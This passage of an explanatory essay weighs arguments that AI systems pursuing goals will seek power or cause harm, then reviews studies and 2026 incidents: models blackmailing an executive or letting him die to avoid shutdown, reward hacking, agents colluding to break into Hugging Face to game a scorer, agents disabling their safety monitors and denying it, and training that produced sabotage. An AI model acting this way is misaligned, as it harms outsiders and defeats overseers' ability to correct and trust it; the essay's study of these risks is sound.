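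Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations. In one, a hopping robot had to move forwards, but its proxy objective rewarded it for leaning forwards. A system that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better than the maximiser in all three simulations. One quantilizer also did clearly better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but in the other two simulations the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory predicted that they would do best at a pinball game, where the guarantee applied, but they didn't.

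A quantilizer may still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's results about retargetable decision procedures, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), cover quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. According to MIRI, a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. So the protection depends on what the designers put in the base distribution, not just on choosing an action that is good enough instead of the best.

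### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

Designers could also score the system's actions instead of their results. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *deontological* and give imitating human actions as an example. If the coding agent's only aim is to act as careful engineers would, it gets no credit for reducing outages and has no reason to look for clever ways to reduce them. Greater competence would make it better at imitating careful engineers, which is much less worrying than making it better at finding loopholes.

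But it may be hard to get anything new out of such a system. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and that this depends on rewarding results. For example, people can't demonstrate how to cure a disease that has no known cure.

Scores for actions can be wrong too. An agent that follows a maintenance manual exactly will also follow its mistakes, and the resulting damage won't lower its score. If the score depends on what a reviewer thinks of each action, a capable system might learn to choose actions that look better than they are. Scoring actions removes the reason to steer the world towards an extreme outcome, but the ordinary risk of bad instructions remains.

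### Does almost any goal end in extinction?

The most extreme claim about competence is *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give the hypothesis this name in *Extinction Risks from AI* but take no position on whether it is true. It is about unlimited optimisation, so someone could accept it and still think that no real system will ever be capable enough for it to matter. It also covers goals that aren't about outcomes, so scoring a system's actions instead wouldn't automatically avoid the problem.

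They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis in four steps:

| Step | Does it use instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|
| 1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms. | No |
| 2. A wrong goal gives the system a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. | Yes |
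| 3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People might also object to the disruption, so the system may have a reason to kill them first. | Not for the dependence on surroundings, but yes for killing people first |
| 4. Restrictions won't stop a powerful enough system. It could work through people, build tools or copies of itself, break the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw. | Partly: the step is about what the system could do, and convergence helps to explain why it would |

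Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot that has to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

Without convergence, the argument no longer covers nearly all goals, but it could still work for some. One of their examples is a system that wants as many microscopic pictures of smiling people as possible. It has to make the pictures out of matter, so if it had enough power it would eventually use the Earth, even if most other systems had no reason to. A system that only had to deliver a quart of milk would not have this reason to take the planet apart.

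Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid fixing a goal in advance by letting the system keep learning what people want. Kovarik and colleagues think this is promising but not a complete solution. Continual training on human feedback can amount to giving the system the goal of maximising people's approval in the long run, and the system could push that goal to an extreme too.

They doubt that a simple mathematical model could settle whether the hypothesis is true. If someone says that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, we can't check her argument with a model in which the Moon stays still. By the same reasoning, a model that could test the argument for extinction would need several features:

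- The things people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If an agent just chooses between "help" and "harm", we learn nothing about how hard those are to define.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle virtually anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a way round restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world and so open to attack, or facts that the designers don't know.

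The model must also be an honest attempt to represent reality. To prove anything with it, experts would have to find nearly optimal strategies for the agent and show that they are nearly optimal. Nobody can do this for the real world, which has all the features on the list, and the many simple models that experts can solve lack some of them. Kovarik and colleagues point out that each feature seems to make a model considerably more complicated, so a model with all of them may be too hard to analyse. Experiments might not help either, because people might have to build the dangerous systems they want to study.

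This is a good reason not to treat the theorems about proxies as evidence for or against extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model represents the things people value as numbers that the system can raise or lower directly. Marklund and colleagues' model has outcomes with rewards, but no people and nothing to dismantle. Kovarik and colleagues do think researchers may be able to split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. For example, Theorem 1 is relevant to whether people could specify a goal precisely enough, but not to whether a system with the wrong goal would take the Earth apart.

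## Would advanced AI systems pursue a goal in the way these arguments assume?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and in Marklund and colleagues' model, the AI system pursues one fixed goal as hard as it can. Most AI agents today run on language models, which first learn by predicting human text, and it isn't obvious that these models or their successors will pursue a goal this way. If they don't, they may be less likely to seek power, less likely to do direct harm, or both.

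### Language models understand what people mean

Thorstad thinks the frightening stories about misspecified goals fit systems whose goals are given as a formula or a bare instruction. A program told only to maximise the time people spend watching videos could easily go badly wrong. A language model has much more information about what people want. When GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours, it cited aims such as reducing suffering, which Thorstad's instruction to cure cancer did not mention.

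Thorstad also tried GPT-4o on a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. Researchers had trained a simple agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys that it didn't need. GPT-4o rejected this strategy because the game awards points for opening chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

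In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build a larger argument on the same idea. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. People can give it a goal in plain English and read its plans. Carlsmith's probabilities for his last four premises multiply to about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if people build human-level AI, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should cut this roughly tenfold. But the figure covers only catastrophes in which people lose control, and they call a system fully aligned if it is unlikely enough to seek power, so a language agent could meet that standard and still do harm such as blacking out a town.

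Bostrom answered this kind of optimism by arguing that a system could understand what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing it. His argument is weaker when applied to a language agent, because the same model understands the instruction and makes the plan.

However, GPT-4o had nothing to gain in conversation from approving of the tumours. Developers who train a system by reinforcement reward it for results, and they may end up rewarding a trick. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it. The robot might have found the trick sooner if it had understood those people better.

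The sentences in a language agent's files also don't fully determine what it does. The file may contain the goal "reduce outages", but what counts as an acceptable way to reduce them depends on the underlying model and isn't written in the file. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked about attacks on the underlying model. Protecting the model in an earlier, somewhat similar proposal would have been costly.

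Misgeneralisation could also lead a system to seek power for its own sake. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters kept collecting them in a world without monsters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it disturbing that a system could come to want power in the same way, although they think language agents can reliably tell means from ends.

### Models trained on human text may not be maximisers

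Classic arguments about AI risk often treat a system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) objects that language models learned to imitate people, so we should expect their goals to be roughly human. The models also became much better at reasoning without any apparent tendency to maximise. In the essay's view, it is hard to imagine a language model counting the same pile of paperclips over and over until it has consumed the world.

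The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI system might not try to improve itself, because it couldn't be sure that a more powerful version would share its goals, just as people can't be sure that the systems they build will share theirs. This casts some doubt on self-improvement as a route to power.

The essay also warns against relying on imitation. Developers create a *reasoning model* by training an ordinary language model further, rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in subjects like mathematics, where a computer can check them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes couldn't understand. If imitation made language models behave like people, this further training could make them stranger again. The most capable models now go through it, so the objection applies less well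 to them than to the models of a few years ago.

Staying close to human text isn't enough to make a goal safe. When a bug at OpenAI reversed GPT-2's reward, the penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour still worked, so the obscene text it wrote was fluent.

AI Frontiers adds that being human-like does not rule out catastrophic risk, since people pose such a risk to each other, partly because they compete for scarce resources. It favors giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some lawsuits, so that they have more reason to cooperate. This may be sensible for systems that want resources, but it would do little about a system that wants nothing beyond what it already has.

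### Goal-directedness comes in degrees

An *expected-utility maximiser* gives every possible outcome a fixed value and always takes the action with the highest value on average. Thorstad notes that many arguments that AI systems will seek power assume the systems will behave roughly like this. He cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that this assumption may not be obvious.

Grace points out that no physical system can maximise expected utility perfectly, because the calculations would be intractable. Real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot might tidy the house very reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more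 single-minded.

A common argument for expecting maximisers is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with the fruit she started with. A capable system would presumably notice this and try to make its preferences more consistent. Grace replies that it might not succeed. Suppose a system with these preferences also likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices an inconsistency involving oranges and pears, and decides to like those two equally. Its preferences have changed, but the original cycle remains. Grace guesses that useless repairs like this are rarer than useful ones, but says she doesn't know.

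Grace also doubts that customers would want a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company by unexpected methods. If maximisers tend to cause trouble, there will be more demand for systems that achieve most of what their users want and don't search much for ways to achieve more. But she expects people to buy systems that pursue goals harder than is good for society, since some of the side effects will fall on others. This is a serious problem when a system can do harm directly, without seeking power. For example, a utility company pays for its own outages but may not pay for all the damage a blackout causes.

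Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, has suggested that people imagine a superintelligent system pursuing a goal because that is how they imagine anything that does interesting things. He accepts that a system with a misspecified goal would be dangerous, but questions whether a superintelligent system has to pursue a goal in this way. It probably doesn't have to, but some people will want agents that can achieve their goals better than they can themselves, and their rivals will then need similar agents to keep up. Shah has called this a good argument, but thinks it leaves room for solutions other than giving a goal-directed agent exactly the right goal.

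### Small errors in values may be harmless

Even a determined maximiser might be safe if its values were close enough to ours. Grace observes that people's values differ, and we don't normally regard that as a catastrophe. If an AI system's values were no further from yours than your neighbour's are, a future it shaped might be no worse for you than one your neighbour shaped. So showing that a system's values are imperfect isn't enough to show that it is dangerous.

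Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out just one thing, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future we would hate. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Similarly, a person trying to list everything people value might forget the dislike of boredom, whereas a system that learns from examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. The website example partly supports her, because the proxy that gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight did well, while the one that gave them no weight did badly.

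But Grace once saw a generated face that was neon green goo. Rare errors like that do little harm in a system that mostly does typical things, but a system that searches hard for the best score may pick one every time, as with the misrated plan among the 1,000. Grace also mentions that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, and its real values could then be almost anything.

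She adds that society uses incentives to get many people with bad values to behave acceptably, though she thinks this probably works less well on more capable agents. It might also work less well on agents that don't seek power. Pay and prison influence people because money and freedom are useful for almost everything else they want to do. If a system has no use for either, we have much less to offer it or threaten it with.

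### A clever system might reconsider its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for existential catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a system needs *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal, is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end.

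They imagine a system that plays Go. If it is clever enough to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude only that this argument for catastrophe is invalid, not that AI is safe.

The obvious response is that the orthogonality thesis is about what a system pursues, not what it can think. A system could understand that making more paperclips is wrong and still make them. Similarly, someone who understands a chessboard very well can't work out from that alone whether she ought to play ordinary chess or suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. People have general intelligence, yet they disagree about what is worth doing, and some keep terrible goals for decades.

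Even if a system did revise its goals, the new ones might not be better. It could decide that people had enslaved it and that it should stop them. Müller and Cannon reply that the results of such reflection wouldn't be random, but a change that isn't random can still be for the worse. A system could also be too busy pursuing its present goal to reflect on it until it had done the damage.

This objection is strongest if moral understanding reliably motivates any agent that has it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it does. Language models' statements about right and wrong can't settle the question, because the models might make the same statements without being motivated by them.

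### Failures may be incoherent

A very different objection is that advanced systems will fail by being a mess instead of by steadily pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times and comparing their mistakes. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. For example, suppose a hospital needs 100 units of power each day:

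| Power supplied | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 or 100, equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be like the one that always supplies 90.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included repairing software, answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and answering questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as a wish to survive. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

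Their clearest result is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions require more reasoning, but errors were also more incoherent in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions, but about as coherent or slightly less so on the hardest ones. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than how to move towards it reliably.

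Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a stable but wrong goal. In the summary on Anthropic's website, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The study met a lot of criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a system is. A system that almost never makes mistakes would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes varied, and a broken one that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments show coherence staying the same or improving with size, and that developers are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult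 problems over long periods.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the clearest result, that longer attempts vary more. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the extra variation would come from the questions, whichever model was answering them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence takes different forms, with different causes and remedies.

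One member of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated its implications. Another defended the main findings in the comments on RobertM's post. He thought we would be in a much better position if unintended goals varied between copies of a system and didn't last. He also pointed out that developers try to reduce total error and don't really try to control how it divides into bias and variance.

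Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation of their results for misaligned goals. They split bias further into the part that comes from a model missing its training objective and the part that comes from the objective being wrong. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because a correct answer is what people wanted. As models improve, variance and the first part of bias should shrink towards zero, but better training won't correct a wrong objective. They worry that the second part would become the main source of error when people specify the objective badly. Their results are therefore evidence against systems inventing stable goals of their own, but hardly any evidence against systems steadily pursuing bad goals that people trained them to pursue.

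The models they tested also date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

### Which objections also apply to direct harm?

To take power from people, a system would probably have to carry out many coordinated steps, often while people tried to stop it. A human-like imitator, a bundle of fixed responses or a hot mess would be much less likely to do this than a determined maximiser. But if people have already given a system enough control, it can cause direct harm in a single step, such as changing one safety threshold on a power grid.

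Müller and Cannon question whether a system could be intelligent enough to escape control and still have a narrow goal. Their objection does little to weaken the case for direct harm, because a narrow system that sets drug doses in hundreds of hospitals doesn't need to escape control to harm patients.

The doubts about maximisers also apply to some direct harms. A system would have to search to find a method as strange as paralysing people's faces to make them smile, and Grace's household robot would never find it. But the robot could still knock over a vase if whoever wrote its responses forgot to include one for vases.

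The points about understanding people and about small errors weaken both arguments, since they give reason to think the goal will be less wrong. They are most convincing about absurdly literal readings of an instruction, and much less convincing about harm that nobody has thought of. The engineers who introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants knew what people wanted from a refrigerator, but they did not know the gases would damage the ozone layer. A system that understood people perfectly could also miss harms that people had not foreseen.

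Incoherence makes direct harm less likely to be catastrophic, though it can still kill people. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same system, and it fails at random in each of them one day in a hundred. On a typical day it will fail in about three hospitals, and the others can take their patients. If the system instead has a flaw in its goal that shows up in every heatwave, it could fail in all 300 on the same day.

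## What have AI systems done so far in pursuit of assigned goals?

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. It tried to separate two reasons an AI agent might harm the people it works for: to achieve the goal they gave it, or to avoid replacement. The experiment let language models read and send a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive called Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

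The researchers varied whether the company's new strategy conflicted with the model's assigned goal, such as promoting American competitiveness, and whether the company planned to replace the model. If a model does harm when there is only a goal conflict, it probably isn't trying to survive. A model that does harm when it faces replacement but no goal conflict is resisting shutdown, either because it values staying on or because it can't finish its task once it is off.

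Each factor was enough on its own, according to Lynch, who is quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* When the researchers removed both, the models almost never acted harmfully. With both in place, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The experiment covered 16 models, and *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among their developers.

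In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94 per cent of runs, according to a commentary by LawAI, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did.

The versions in which the model faced only a conflict of goals show that a model can do harm without any interest in its own future. In one scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared its assigned goal. The leak was a goal-specific means, because it would not help a model with an unrelated goal. Blackmail in response to a threat of replacement is harder to interpret. Instrumental convergence predicts it, but the model might also be copying what AI systems do in the stories it was trained on.

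### Were the scenarios too contrived?

Lynch said he had tried hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. The scenarios left the model few harmless ways to protect its goal and put the compromising emails right in front of it, so we can't infer from them how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company.

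A deeper objection is that a language model can recognise the scenario as a story in which blackmail obviously comes next, and continue it. The blogger Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replies that we still don't want a model to resort to blackmail, even in an unrealistic scenario. He worries more that a model will notice it is in a test and play along.

Zvi is right about safety, because a model with access to a real email account can send harmful emails even if it is playing a villain. But the objection that the model is only continuing a story matters a lot for the question of motive. If the objection is correct, the experiment shows how the model interpreted the scenario but doesn't show whether it has a motive to survive.

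Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that Claude Opus 4 wasn't misbehaving just because it took the scenario for fiction. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. However, what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a replication from 2026, tested 22 models from nine developers, usually with 100 runs in each condition. With the ordinary instructions, the rates differed enormously between models and between scenarios:

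| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Letting the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also scored 0 or 1 per cent in all three scenarios, even when the instructions said that no human would review their actions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, a big change from Claude Opus 4. Either the developers have largely fixed the problem or the newer models recognise the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified it as a test. Outsiders can't easily check whether GPT-5.5 did too, because OpenAI doesn't show them its models' full reasoning.

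The replication also tested models that faced a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals. The smaller models blackmailed in 0 or 1 per cent of runs. DeepSeek Chat did so in 24 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when it faced both. The DeepSeek Chat result agrees with the original experiment, which found that a threat of replacement alone could be enough to lead larger models to blackmail.

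Instructions greatly reduced blackmail by some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate fell from 95 per cent to 10 per cent when the researchers told it not to jeopardise human safety, whereas DeepSeek Chat's didn't improve. A model that mostly stops blackmailing when given a one-sentence instruction seems willing to use any method it thinks is allowed, and is probably not strongly committed to surviving no matter what.

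### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking, or scoring well on a proxy objective in a way the objective's designers did not intend, gives much clearer evidence about motive. When a model alters a test so that its broken code passes, the obvious motive is to pass the test rather than to survive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at one set of research-engineering tasks. It found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The main difference seems to be that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, o3 said no all ten times. This suggests that a system may understand what people want and still not do it.

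In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini changed the tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the problems in one version of the benchmark.

By 2026, AI systems were cheating in more elaborate ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. It had considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI also found that one of its training runs rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

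Most of this cheating does little damage, because the worst result is a false score. It matters because the same behaviour could be disastrous in a system with more delegated power, such as Marklund and colleagues' coding agent on the power grid. Some cheating also requires access that nobody gave the agent, which makes it harder to separate from power-seeking.

### Breaking into Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which would prove that it had succeeded. Under its instructions, it would fail if it used any other method.

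Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the benchmark authors' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

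The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

By then, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. It had AI tools examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and they found several reasons, often in the same agent:

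| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

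METR's investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, and Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, also described the attack as an attempt to do well in an exam. The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for, but in all of them the agents were trying to pass.

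The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that were in contact with the others when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused, and others ruled out particular methods, such as emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

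The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The attack harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, but the harm was local, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

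It didn't help the agents, who could have submitted the right answer days earlier because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flag.

### Was the attack power-seeking?

The agents took access that nobody had given them, which is power-seeking in the ordinary sense. They could not have carried out the attack without doing so, because Hugging Face's systems were outside the power delegated to them. The incident is therefore an example of a narrow, temporary goal leading agents to seek power because they thought it would help, rather than an example of harm without power-seeking.

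That is some support for instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents METR examined showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and information because it might be useful to the group. These resources would help with many goals, but they were especially useful to agents whose task was hacking.

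The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the theory less well. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their tasks, so that the others could learn something. Before one experiment, another agent told the volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. An agent with a lot of its budget left hesitated to end its run early, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

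A defender of convergence could reply that these agents had no reason to survive, because they believed they had already lost their chance of a good score and that others would carry on the work. This is a good reply, and it fits Omohundro's explanation of why a chess robot would avoid shutdown. But it also means we can't assume that every copy of a system will resist shutdown, and a group of agents can be persistent and destructive even if each of them is willing to stop.

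The incident only partly fits Hägele and colleagues' suggestion that AI failures will be a "hot mess". The agents often got in each other's way, and many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Yet hundreds of them worked towards the same harmful end for days.

METR's account has important limitations. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI had not asked them to investigate how training produced the behaviour.

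### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, according to the Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model had been assigned to attack a company and did so competently, but it attacked the wrong one. If it didn't know that the business was real, it made a factual mistake, and its goal may not have been misaligned.

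In the other cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed, an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts and then backed off, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Two of these models apparently tried to stop, which we would not expect from a system seeking as much access as possible.

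OpenAI's agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two incidents from October. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so.

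Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI named no outside victims. The first case looks like an instruction taken too far. The second is more worrying because of the denial, but the model could have removed the monitor by accident, and the denial could have been an ordinary false statement. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring. Either way, a system can weaken people's ability to correct it even if it isn't trying to escape correction.

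A clearer candidate for power-seeking is the behaviour of ROME, a model that researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba described in December 2025. Its agents tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. Money and computing capacity are standard examples of convergent resources, so a supporter of the theory would naturally cite this case. But we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the agents wanted resources for some further purpose or had picked up a purposeless habit in training.

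Some cases don't fit either explanation well. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

Public reports often omit the details we would need to judge an AI system's motives. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". This sounds like resistance to human control, but we can't tell from the phrase alone what the agent was trying to achieve.

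### Side effects of narrow training

OpenAI's explanation for the email scripts, that training for one thing caused something else, is plausible partly because researchers have deliberately produced much stranger side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without saying so. They then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, and it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

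The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model wrote the same code but didn't become broadly misaligned. So the model that did become misaligned probably learned more than how to write bad code. It may have learned to be the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

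Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) also produced the effect in models far smaller than GPT-4o, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. That year, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a toxic character and helped to control the behaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model, which suggests that the damage may be easy to undo once someone notices it.

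Reward hacking can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

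These models didn't do harm as a step towards their assigned tasks, and trying to survive doesn't explain most of what they did. Their training changed how they tended to behave in general. This suggests that, even without convergence, a system with a narrow flaw could be dangerous in other areas too. For example, a flaw in how it writes code could affect how it gives medical advice.

Training could also affect how a system responds to shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes resistance to shutdown among its target behaviours, and defines it to include pleading, bargaining, delaying and asking for backups. If training can make a model do these things, a model might resist shutdown without having worked out that survival would help it achieve anything. Power-seeking could then occur even if the theory of instrumental convergence were false.

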